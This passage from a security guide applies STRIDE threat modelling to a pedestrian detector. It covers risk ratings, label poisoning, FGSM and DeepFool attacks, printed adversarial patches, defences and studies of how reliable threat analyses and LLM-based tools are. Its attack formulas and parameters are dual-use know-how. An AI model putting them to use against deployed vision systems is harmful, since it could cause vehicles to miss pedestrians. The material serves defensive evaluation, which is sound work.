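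Security researchers disagree about whether to keep word-based ratings. *STRIDESEA* (Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues, 2025) describes low, medium and high ratings as easy to apply and to explain to managers but "highly subjective", and uses a quantitative method instead. *SecMLOps*, which Jaskolka also co-wrote, uses word-based ratings.

For VLPD, the published letters are good enough to start a discussion about where bad data could enter the pipeline, but too coarse to guide decisions such as whether to spend money on signed model files or a second camera.

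### A fuller row for the deployed detector

A team can record more of its reasoning by giving each judgement its own column. The table below expands the row for P-4. The likelihood letters are the published ones, and the other entries are illustrative judgements for a car that relies on VLPD alone to brake for pedestrians, before the team adds any controls.

| Threat | Likelihood | System impact | Operational consequence | Evidence | Confidence |
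|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: a program poses as P-4 and sends false boxes to the planner | L | High: the planner gets the attacker's boxes | Severe: the car may not brake for a person | No test on VLPD | Low |
| Tampering: an altered live image hides pedestrians | M | High: many more missed pedestrians | Severe: the car may hit a person | In one experiment, small pixel changes raised VLPD's log-average miss rate from 9.9% to 35.6%; no road test | High for impact on digital images; low for likelihood |
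| Repudiation: someone replaces the model and no log records it | M | None from the missing record itself | Moderate: engineers take longer to find a safe version | Reasoning only | Low |
| Information disclosure: someone copies the deployed model | M | None: the detector keeps working | Moderate: the company loses a trade secret, and the copy helps later attackers | VLPD's code is public, so this concerns a private version | Medium |
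| Denial of service: an attacker overloads P-4 so that boxes arrive late | H | High: late or missing detections | Severe: in the earlier braking example, a one-second delay caused a collision at about 28 km/h | A calculation of the consequence; no test of the attack on VLPD | Medium for consequence; low for likelihood |
| Elevation of privilege: an intruder takes control of P-4 | M | High: the intruder can delete any box | Severe: the car may hit a person | No test on VLPD | Low |

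Readers can now see how the text and the matrix might both be right about adversarial examples, which the original cell had no room to explain. The likelihood is medium but the consequence is severe, so the overall risk could still be high.

The team also uses the evidence column to decide what to do next. Denial of service has the higher likelihood rating, but nothing published about VLPD supports it, so an engineer could spend a day trying to overload P-4 before the team buys equipment to prevent that. For tampering, an experiment has already shown that the detector is vulnerable, so the team can start on controls while it tests how well the attack works outdoors.

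*On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how such diagrams should show uncertainty. A confidence column is a simple way to show it, but the team should not multiply confidence with the other scores. Low confidence in a severe threat is a reason to investigate it, and multiplying by a low confidence score would move the threat down the list.

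The team could rank the rows without arithmetic by sorting them first by operational consequence and then by likelihood. At P-4, denial of service would come first, followed by tampering and elevation of privilege, tied, and then spoofing. The drawback is that this rule puts a very unlikely severe threat above a near-certain moderate one, though everyone can see that choice and challenge it.

Filling in five columns for all 96 cells would take 480 entries, many of them for threats that hardly matter. The team could keep the letter matrix as an index and write full rows only for threats with a high likelihood or a severe consequence. It should include severe threats even when their likelihood is rated low, because a low rating may only mean that nobody has looked for evidence.

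## Testing the ratings and the controls by experiment

A team can attack the detector, first without controls and then with them, to replace some of its judgements about system impact with measurements. Zhang and colleagues did this for VLPD, but their experiment covers only a few of the threats in the matrix and parts of two of the ten proposed controls.

### From the matrix to ten controls

Zhang and colleagues number their controls SC-1 to SC-10 and arrange them under six security goals, such as confidentiality and availability. The table below groups the controls by the threat each one mainly addresses.

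| Threat | Controls | Tested on VLPD |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | SC-8: multi-factor authentication | No |
| Tampering, including adversarial examples | SC-3: adversarial training; SC-4: input validation; SC-5: checksums and digital signatures | SC-3 and, in part, SC-4 |
| Repudiation | SC-10: audit trails and monitoring | No |
| Information disclosure | SC-1: encryption; SC-2: access controls | No |
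| Denial of service | SC-6: backup components and data paths; SC-7: firewalls and intrusion prevention | No |
| Elevation of privilege | SC-9: rules on what each role may do | No |

Some controls are poorly matched to the threats. SC-8 combines a password, a security token and a biometric check, so it protects accounts that people log in to. It cannot authenticate a camera or a downloaded dataset, so it does little to prevent the spoofing of incoming images, which has high threat ratings.

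SC-3 is the easiest control to follow from the matrix to a working measure. The team rated the likelihood of tampering at P-4, the deployed detector, as medium. The matching goal is integrity, and the requirement is to make the model less susceptible to adversarial manipulation. The data scientist then showed that a simple attack called FGSM could fool the detector, so the team chose adversarial training. Software makes the adversarial examples for this training by changing each image in several small steps that increase the detector's error, while keeping every pixel within a set limit of its original value.

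### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt VLPD with its original training settings and used CityPersons, which has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images. They scored each version by its log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of its miss rates at nine thresholds. The rebuilt detector scored 9.9% on the "Reasonable" group, which contains pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. This is close to the 9.41% that Liu and colleagues reported for the original.

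The experiment used one attack on the training data and two on the images the finished detector receives:

- Label poisoning moved the centre of each pedestrian label to another object with a probability of 10%.
- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel once, in the direction that increases the detector's error. The altered image is x + ε × sign(g), where x is the original image, g is the gradient of the error and ε is the size of the change. The main test used ε = 0.03, or about 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.
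- DeepFool searches step by step for a very small change r that makes the model wrong, then goes slightly further. The altered image is x + (1 + ξ) × r. With ξ = 0.03, the final change is 3% larger than r.

The defended version combined CutMix, early stopping, adversarial training and distillation. CutMix pastes pieces of training images, along with their labels, into one another. Early stopping ended training after 15 passes through the data without improvement on the validation images. Adversarial training limited pixel changes to 0.02, and distillation trained one model to imitate another. The figures below are log-average miss rates in per cent.

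| Attack | Reasonable, undefended | Reasonable, defended | Heavily hidden, undefended | Heavily hidden, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 | 48.2 | 44.7 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 | 61.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 | 56.8 | 48.3 |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 | 58.7 | 47.1 |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 | 63.3 | 49.2 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 |

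The defences removed most of the damage. FGSM added 25.7 percentage points to the undefended detector's miss rate in the Reasonable group, but only 3.5 points to the defended detector's. When both digital attacks were combined, the defended detector still missed twice as many pedestrians as it did without an attack.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Among heavily hidden pedestrians, the undefended detector did slightly better against poisoning and FGSM together (58.7%) than against FGSM alone (61.4%). Poisoned labels should not help a detector, so results may vary by a few points between training runs. The table gives one figure for each condition and no margin of error. Zhang and colleagues mention no test images other than the 500 validation images. If they used the same images to decide when to stop training and to score the detector, it would probably do somewhat worse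 on new images.

#### Which defences did the work

Zhang and colleagues also compared the full set of defences with CutMix alone, distillation alone, and early stopping combined with adversarial training. With 15% of labels poisoned, the full set had a miss rate of about 22%, compared with 30% for early stopping with adversarial training, 35% for CutMix and 40% for distillation. Under the strongest FGSM attack (ε = 0.05), the full set's miss rate stayed below 25%, while that of early stopping with adversarial training reached about 35%.

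The researchers describe the full set as consistently better, but they also report that early stopping and adversarial training together sometimes matched or beat it. A team with little time could therefore start with those two and add the others only if its own tests show a benefit. The comparison doesn't show how much each of the two contributes, because the researchers always used them together.

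The results provide little evidence about input validation. Zhang and colleagues count CutMix and early stopping as forms of SC-4, but neither detects or rejects suspicious images. They report no separate results for the anomaly detection that SC-4 describes.

### What the defences cost

The defended detector took 47 milliseconds per image, compared with 39 for the undefended one, which reduced its speed from about 26 images a second to 21. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 centimetres in the added 8 milliseconds. Security monitoring also used 2.3 GB of memory and 12–15% more processor time. The timings come from an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, so a team would have to repeat the measurements on the car's own computer.

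Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the delay to adversarial training, which they say makes models 15–20% slower. This is puzzling because adversarial training changes a model's weights but not the number of calculations it performs. In *AdROD*, a study of defences for vehicle cameras, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training added no delay. Input checks, which Zhang and colleagues estimate take 5–8 milliseconds per image, could account for the whole delay.

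The loss of accuracy from the defences is also uncertain. In the main results, the defences raised the miss rate when there was no attack from 9.9% to 11.4%. In a separate comparison of training times, the undefended detector had a miss rate of 11.3%, and a version with early stopping and adversarial training had one of 16.35% at the same pixel limit of 0.02. Doubling the limit to 0.04 raised the miss rate to 23.65% and lengthened training from 320 passes through the data to 450. The two comparisons used different defences, but that doesn't explain why the undefended detector's miss rate was 9.9% in one and 11.3% in the other.

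The detector pays this cost all the time, whereas the benefit appears only during an attack. Suppose a share p of all pedestrians appear in images altered by FGSM. Treating the log-average miss rate as an ordinary miss rate, the defences reduce the total number of missed pedestrians only if:

20.7 × p > 1.5 × (1 − p)

This gives p > 6.8%. For poisoning, p is the probability that someone has poisoned the release, and the threshold is about 14%. An attack on 7% of all pedestrians would be extraordinary, so the defences would probably cause more misses than they prevent. But counting misses is too crude, because an attacker can choose a moment when a miss is fatal, while many ordinary misses last a single frame or involve people outside the car's path. The calculation shows that a team can't settle the trade-off without estimating how likely an attack is.

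### Which ratings the results support

The experiment provides evidence on six of the 96 cells in the matrix: spoofing and tampering at EE-1 and DF-1, and tampering at P-3 and P-4. It supports rating the system impact as high for those cells when VLPD has no defences, and shows that the defences limit the damage from the attacks tested.

The experiment does not measure likelihood, because the researchers already had access to the labels and pixels, which an attacker would first have to obtain. They also did not alter a real scene, and field tests on production cars have shown that success rates reported in papers can carry over poorly to the road. The researchers did not test denial of service, information disclosure or elevation of privilege, although denial of service accounts for two of the six cells rated high.

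The experiment also can't show that the data flow diagram helped, because there was no comparison with a team that chose its defences without one. Label poisoning and FGSM are standard attacks, so a machine-learning engineer might have tested them anyway.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they recalculated the FGSM and DeepFool images for the defended detector or reused images made for the undefended one. Reused images would show only that an old attack had stopped working. Even a recalculated FGSM attack is a fairly easy test, because it changes the image in one step without refining the change further.

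A small change to an attack can overturn a result. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested AARD, a defence whose developers had reported an average precision (a detection score from 0 to 100, where higher is better) of 41.5 under attack. They used the developers' code and model and kept the limit on pixel changes at 8 out of 255 levels, about the same as in the VLPD experiment. When they changed only the size of each step in a multi-step attack, the score fell to 0.7. The defence relied on recognising altered images, and it missed those altered by several small changes made one after another.

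Ordinary adversarial training did better in the same tests, scoring 20.7 under attack. But it lowered the score on normal images from 76.2 to 54.8, a much larger loss than the main VLPD results suggest. The figures aren't directly comparable because the detectors and scores differ, but they are a good reason to retest VLPD with a multi-step attack.

#### Printed patches and clothing

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences against printed patches, mainly on person detection, and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. One defence, LGS, looks for areas where pixels change abruptly, so an attacker can get past it with a smoother patch. Another, PAD, remained fairly robust but took about 30 seconds per image. In physical tests, it also tended to mistake people for patches, which is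 a serious fault in a pedestrian detector.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested defences against a patch and two patterns that cover a person's clothing, adapting the attacks to each defence. Their own method, also called PBCAT, trains on small patches combined with slight changes to the whole image. The table gives average precision for the Faster R-CNN detector.

| Defence | Patch | Repeating clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
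|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Best of ten defences without adversarial training | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial training on slight whole-image changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The third row is the closest to the defence that Zhang and colleagues used. It helped this detector, but did not reliably help others. On FCOS, the same kind of training reduced the score against the patch from 53.9 to 29.9. After this training, DN-DETR scored 0.0 and 0.1 against the two clothing patterns. A team therefore cannot assume that adversarial training protects VLPD from a printed pattern. A likely reason, according to *LipSSD* (2026), is that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack goal, limit on the change and measure of error, so the protection may not transfer to other attacks.

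#### Recording what the attacker knows

Wu and colleagues tested their defence, AdROD, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. AdROD generates new random variants of the detector for each frame, so an attacker cannot prepare for the exact variants in use. The test used patches designed to hide stop signs in 256 images. Without the defence, the basic attack succeeded in 72.8% of the images.

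| What the attacker knows | Success against AdROD |
|---|---|
| The original detector | 19.5% |
| The original detector and some past variants | 24.1% |
| The original detector and the program that generates variants | 25.7% |
| All of these | 24.5% |

In the last three rows, the attacker designed each patch against two variants at once. With ten variants, success fell to between 15.3% and 18.4%, below the result for the attacker who knew only the original detector. A better-informed attacker could still use the simpler patch, so these attacks were not the best available. Even 25.7% may therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

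Test results also depend on the attack software. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation can create a false sense of security. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks attack implementations by how well they perform under the same conditions. Because a weak attack makes any defence look good, a team should record which code it used and how much computing time it gave the attack.

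### Changing a rating after a test

A test result can change a rating consistently only if the team has defined the levels beforehand. VLPD's security policy sets an 80% threshold for performance under FGSM and DeepFool but doesn't define performance. If performance means the share of pedestrians found, the policy allows the miss rate to rise from 9.9% to 27.9%, and the defended detector passes. If the threshold instead limits the miss rate to 9.9% ÷ 0.8, or 12.4%, the same detector fails both tests.

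The policy's limit for DeepFool is also weak. It applies to attacks with ξ up to 0.03, but ξ only sets how far the attack goes beyond the change it has found. Raising ξ from 0.03 to 0.05 makes the total change only 2% larger. A limit on the total change would better reflect the strength of the attack.

In the example below, system impact is low if an attack raises the miss rate from the original 9.9% by less than 2 percentage points, medium for 2 to 10 points, and high for more than 10. The likelihood letters come from the published matrix.

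| Threat | Likelihood | Impact without defences | Impact with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves 10% of the training labels | H | High (+11.8) | Medium (+2.9) |
| Someone alters live frames with FGSM | M | High (+25.7) | Medium (+5.0) |
| Someone alters live frames with DeepFool | M | High (+28.5) | Medium (+8.2) |
| Someone alters live frames with both | M | High (+51.5) | High (+12.9) |
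| Someone puts up a printed pattern by the road | H | Not measured | Not measured |

The likelihood stays the same because these defences do not stop anyone from reaching the labels or the frames. To lower it, the team would have to test a control that blocks access, such as signatures on the frames. The three attacks on live frames all belong to the cell for tampering at P-4. If that cell has room for only one rating, the team should keep the worst, which is high. A medium rating should also return to high if a stronger attack succeeds. For example, if a multi-step attack raised the defended miss rate to 30%, the increase of 20.1 points would make the impact high.

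A team needs to test the whole vehicle before changing the operational consequence rating. Wu and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign that carried an adversarial patch. One version of AdROD ran continuously, while the other switched on after a tracked object suddenly disappeared. Neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the on-demand version occasionally missed one because it had too few frames in which to start tracking the sign. A team might therefore give the two versions the same consequence rating for a car park but different ratings for a city street.

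The record should also include the test conditions. In the researchers' own outdoor test, the attack succeeded 2.5% of the time against the continuous version. In recordings from an external vehicle security challenge, where a wider camera view made the sign appear smaller, two versions of the patch succeeded 21.9% and 31.0% of the time.

### Recording the residual risk

Zhang and colleagues require teams to document trade-offs between security and performance and to review the security settings every quarter. They don't publish a record of the residual risk for VLPD. The example below is such a record for the FGSM attack.

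| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone alters live frames before they reach P-4 |
| Version tested | VLPD with all four defences and a pixel limit of 0.02 in adversarial training |
| Test | FGSM with ε = 0.03 on the 500 CityPersons validation images |
| Attacker | Can change every pixel; knowledge of the defences not stated |
| Result | Miss rate of 14.9%, compared with 35.6% without defences |
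| Likelihood | Medium, unchanged |
| System impact | Medium for this attack, until the team has run an adaptive multi-step attack |
| Operational consequence | Severe, unchanged, because the car may still hit a person it misses |
| Residual risk | The attack still causes extra misses; protection against stronger changes and printed patterns is unknown |
| Cost of the defences | 1.5 points more misses without an attack, and possibly about 5; 8 milliseconds per image on an A100 |
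| Other ratings to recheck | Information disclosure at P-3 and P-4, since adversarial training can make membership inference easier |
| Decision | The business stakeholder accepts the risk for a limited trial with a safety driver, but not for driverless use |
| Review when | The weights change, someone publishes a stronger attack, or the quarterly review is due |

The decision in this example is illustrative. It needs a named person because the experiment can't determine how much risk is acceptable. If the company later removed the safety driver, the detector's test results would stay the same, but the team would have to reconsider the decision.

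## How complete and repeatable the analysis is

A threat analysis is complete if the team finds every threat that matters, and repeatable if a second team would find the same threats and rate them the same way. Researchers have measured how complete and repeatable people's analyses are, but mostly on ordinary software such as a digital newspaper, a phone app and a banking website. None of the test systems was a pedestrian detector, so the results are only a rough guide for a team analysing VLPD.

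### How many threats a team finds

Over three years, Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online. In the main study, ten teams drew diagrams with 14 elements on average, close to the 16 in the VLPD diagram. Each team spent about 25 person-hours on the whole task. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 counting the time they spent writing the threats up.

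Precision, the share of listed threats that are correct, does not reveal what a team overlooked. Recall does:

recall = correct threats listed ÷ (correct threats listed + threats overlooked)

The first team listed 21 threats, 18 of them correct, and missed another 44. Its precision was 18 ÷ 21 = 0.86 and its recall was 18 ÷ 62 = 0.29. A reader who checked only the listed threats would have thought the analysis was good.

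Across the ten teams, precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36. The best team found 53 of 55 threats, and without it average recall falls to 0.29. The weakest team found eight of 60. The best team also had the smallest diagram, with seven elements. Teams that worked longer or drew larger diagrams did not tend to find more correct threats.

The teams overlooked denial-of-service threats most often, missing almost three times as many as they found. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that every team forgot, and suspected that the 20-entry checklist for denial of service had overwhelmed the teams. For repudiation, the teams reported about as many wrong threats as correct ones, often because their descriptions were too vague to be realistic.

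The students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. They rated the method's steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to find more of them. Finishing the VLPD chart quickly and without arguments is therefore not a sign that the list is complete.

The recall figures also depend on what the researchers counted as a threat. They used Microsoft's published checklists and counted a threat as overlooked if it applied to the system but the team gave no example of it, so threats outside the checklists could not count as overlooked. Because the checklists were written for ordinary software, a team could score 100% on this measure and still miss a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian.

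In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the newspaper system with login and access controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements, and the work took about 74 hours per team. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31, so recall was low even when the system had security controls.

### Ranking assets before looking for threats

Because teams miss so many threats, it matters which ones they find. In a risk-last analysis, the team lists threats and then ranks them, while in a risk-first analysis it decides which assets matter most and looks for threats to those. Tuma and colleagues compared the two approaches at Volvo with seven professionals, who had six hours to analyse a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. The risk-first team used the extended diagram notation described earlier.

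| Correct threats | Risk-last team (3 people) | Risk-first team (4 people) | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 6 |

The risk-first team found every high-priority threat that the risk-last team found, and four more. The risk-last team found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished about an hour early. It also listed 15 threats with too little detail for the researchers to judge, such as "The phone can be hacked." Neither team listed a threat that was clearly wrong.

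Recordings of the sessions suggest that the results differed because the risk-first team discussed in more detail how each attack would work and whether it was feasible. In places where that team found high- or medium-priority threats, the risk-last team saw no vulnerability and wrote notes such as "Repudiation is not a problem."

Comparing two teams can show how experts work and that their results can differ, but not which method is better, because the difference could come from the people. In the newspaper study, 12 pairs of teams analysed the same part of the system with the same method, and in four pairs one team found at least twice as many correct threats as the other. The eight-to-four result at Volvo could therefore have arisen even if the methods were equally good. The risk-first team also had an extra member, a trainee, and some of the researchers had helped develop the risk-first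 method.

### What a diagram adds and what it costs

In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) tested whether a data flow diagram helps people understand a system's security. They gave 24 master's students the source code of two Java web applications, each made up of many small services. Every student analysed one application with a diagram and the other without. The students answered six questions about facts such as which service handles authorisation and whether certain connections are encrypted.

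Students averaged 6.75 points out of 9 with a diagram and 4.79 without, an increase of 41%. They improved most on a question about which services one service connects to, where the average score doubled. The students also had to point to the code that proved each answer, and the diagram didn't help with this. They scored 2.71 out of 9 with it and 3.08 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

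The experiment shows that a diagram helps people find facts about a system, but not that it helps them find threats, because nobody was asked to list any. Some answers, such as a port number, were printed on the diagram.

The students took about the same time with a diagram (35 minutes) as without one (34 minutes), but they didn't have to draw the diagrams because a program had extracted them from the code. At Volvo, drawing the diagram took the risk-last team about an hour and the risk-first team most of a three-hour session, or roughly 3 and 12 person-hours. Automatic extraction would save some of this work for VLPD, but the code may not represent roadside objects or the people who label the images, so the team would have to add those by hand.

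A data flow diagram may be less useful for checking an existing list of threats. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to separate real threats from fabricated ones. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, the data flow diagram had no significant effect on their performance. They still considered it more useful when they had both diagrams.

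### Help from language models

A language model can produce a threat list from a system description in minutes, but someone still has to decide which threats are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, studied that decision in a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student judged ten real and ten invented threats to two software tasks: updating a code repository on GitHub and releasing a program on Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of computers. Some students received a diagram, some could ask GPT-3.5 for advice, some had both, and some had neither. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

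| Material | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Invented threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with model advice accepted more real threats but also more invented ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The group with both aids scored little better than 10, the score for accepting every threat. All the students with access to the model took its first answer.

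Mbaka and Tuma conclude that the diagram made no major difference. But their test for real threats gave a p-value of 0.048, just under their threshold of 0.05, and the students without a diagram did better. With about ten students per group, this is weak evidence that the diagram did harm. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models, so a team would probably get better advice today. Mbaka and Tuma ran the pilot to prepare for an experiment with professionals, who might question the advice more than the students did.

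#### Tools that write the threat list

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that works directly from a picture of a diagram. Three models that process images and text each propose threats, and a fourth combines these into one list. The developers trained the image models on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams labelled with threats. They report how closely the models learned to reproduce those examples, which is weak evidence of how well they would handle diagrams that people draw of real systems. The tool also adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on AI agents, but this category doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector.

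Grofsky (2025) developed AegisShield, a tool for small organisations without security specialists, and compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 threats identified by experts from 15 case studies. The two sets were similar in meaning. The tool matched 85.4% of threats to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. A match shows that the attack is a known type, but the threat may still not apply to the system being analysed. The figure also doesn't measure how many threats the tool missed.

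#### Evaluations with known answers

No agreed benchmark for evaluating threat models existed when *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposed the tool of that name. Its developers later compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026). They used a cloud application and a banking application, both deliberately flawed, with 70 known flaws in total. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat on a tool's list described it or the condition that made it possible.

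| Tool and input | Cloud application (7 flaws) | Banking application (63 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, without extra documentation | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | Not tested | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | Not tested | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, both documented versions merged | Not tested | 58 |

Adamov and colleagues report that ThreMoLIA covered 92.9% of the flaws overall and Microsoft's tool covered 55.7%. The higher figure uses the merged result, which drew on documents that Microsoft's tool did not receive. Without those documents, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of the 70 flaws, or 76%, which is still clearly better than Microsoft's tool. The advantage was greatest for newer types of flaw, such as the ten in the bank's AI customer support, all of which Microsoft's tool missed.

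The test did not penalise false alarms, so a tool could have scored 100% by listing every conceivable threat. False alarms matter in practice because a team has to pay someone to read the list. In the newspaper study, about one threat in five was wrong, even though people wrote them all.

Comparisons with human threat lists have been less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models from six tools. The two test systems used biometric authentication, which is closer to perception than most of the software in these studies. The tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding threats that experts had identified. Models may find planted flaws more easily because these tend to be well-known types.

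Expert threat lists are also incomplete. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models proposed some plausible threats missing from the reference list, although their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work. Marking every unlisted threat as wrong would therefore underestimate a model's precision.

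*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, found the opposite. The researchers ran a tool called STRIDE-GPT on five versions of the system, and all 124 threats it produced matched entries in their own catalogue. They acknowledge that giving the tool the same definitions they used for the catalogue may have increased the agreement.

Smaller models can struggle even to choose the right STRIDE category. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight fairly small open models in 52 configurations on six threats to 5G phone networks. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough for reliable use. Extra training on security or telecoms texts didn't consistently help. These results are weak evidence about the largest current models, but they matter to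 a car maker that wants to keep its designs confidential by running a small model on its own computers.

A team could test a model on finished analyses before relying on it. *ACSE-Eval* (2025) provides 100 cloud architectures with expert threat models. For a perception system, the team could plant weaknesses in a copy of the VLPD pipeline, such as an unsigned encoder and a label store that anyone can edit, and count how many the model finds from the diagram.

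#### Three methods on a company's AI system

In July 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* reported a trial of three threat modelling methods designed for AI. The researchers applied them to a small company's system that uses language models to process customers' e-mails and write market reports. They compared the results with ten categories of risk for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant.

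One method covered three of the nine categories and the other two covered four each. Using all three would still have covered only four, because they shared the same gaps, such as supply-chain weaknesses. VLPD depends on an encoder from an outside supplier, so a team analysing it could still miss relevant threats after adding a second method if neither method covers the supply chain.

Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, and asked for templates, short training sessions and a link to their existing task-tracking system. They hadn't used the methods, so their answers show which features appealed to them but can't establish how much work each method would take.

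### Would two teams rate the same detector alike?

Only one team produced the published VLPD ratings, so there is no second set to compare them with. The Volvo study gives some reason to expect differences between teams. Its two teams found 19 distinct correct threats in total, but only six appeared on both lists. Ratings can be compared only for threats that both teams find.

People seem to agree much more when they judge the same written threats against clear criteria. In the newspaper study, two experts independently marked 260 threats as correct or incorrect and disagreed on fewer than 4%. They had decided beforehand which threats applied and used three written criteria. Likelihood is harder to judge, and the VLPD ratings have no such criteria.

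A team can measure its own agreement by having two people rate the same list separately. The percentage of matching ratings is misleading on its own because some matches occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

A is the share of ratings that match and C is the share expected to match by chance. In the VLPD matrix, 50% of the likelihood letters are low, 44% medium and 6% high. Two analysts who assigned letters at random in these proportions would agree on about 45% of cells. If two analysts whose ratings had the same proportions agreed on 70 of the 96 cells, or 73%, kappa would be (0.73 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45) = 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

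Kappa treats a disagreement between low and high the same as one between low and medium, so the team should look at the largest disagreements individually. High agreement does not prove that the ratings are right, because two analysts who had read the same paper on adversarial posters might both overrate that threat.

#### Checks that help

Independent ratings are useful only if people write them down before discussing them. Otherwise, the most senior person's opinion may become everyone's rating. Team members can list threats separately, merge the lists, rate the merged list separately, and then discuss the differences. They should keep the original ratings, because a cell that one person rated low and another rated high is less certain than one they both rated medium.

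Many disagreements may come from different assumptions. One analyst might rate tampering with DF-1 as high because anyone can alter a public dataset before the team downloads it, while another rates it as low because they assume the team checks the dataset's signature. In the newspaper study, one team assumed storage was unlimited, which removed some denial-of-service threats. Another assumed other systems shared the storage, which added information disclosure threats. Both teams wrote these assumptions down, so the researchers could take them into account. The risk-last team at Volvo agreed on some assumptions without recording them, which would make its analysis harder to repeat.

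A second pass by interaction, at least for flows that cross a trust boundary, gives the team another chance to find threats that depend on two elements together. If the team also uses a language model, it should finish its own list before asking for the model's. People can easily accept a model's answer instead of using their own judgement, as the students who accepted GPT-3.5's first answer did.

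Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ threats on both lists

For the Volvo study, this gives 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26 threats. The teams found 19 between them, so they may have missed about seven. The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every threat is equally easy to find. The risk-first team deliberately skipped some threats, which reduced the overlap and may have made the estimate too high.

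More often, the estimate will be too low, because people tend to miss the same difficult threats. This happened in the ThreMoLIA test, where the banking application had 63 known flaws. The two documented versions found 54 and 52 flaws, and 58 when merged, so 48 were on both lists. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 58.5, which wrongly suggests that the merged list was almost complete.

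A team can test itself more directly by asking an outsider to write ten realistic threats to the detector and keep them hidden until the analysis is finished. If the team has found four of the ten, its recall on them is 40%, though with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Each threat the team missed can still help it find a missing element or an unchecked assumption.
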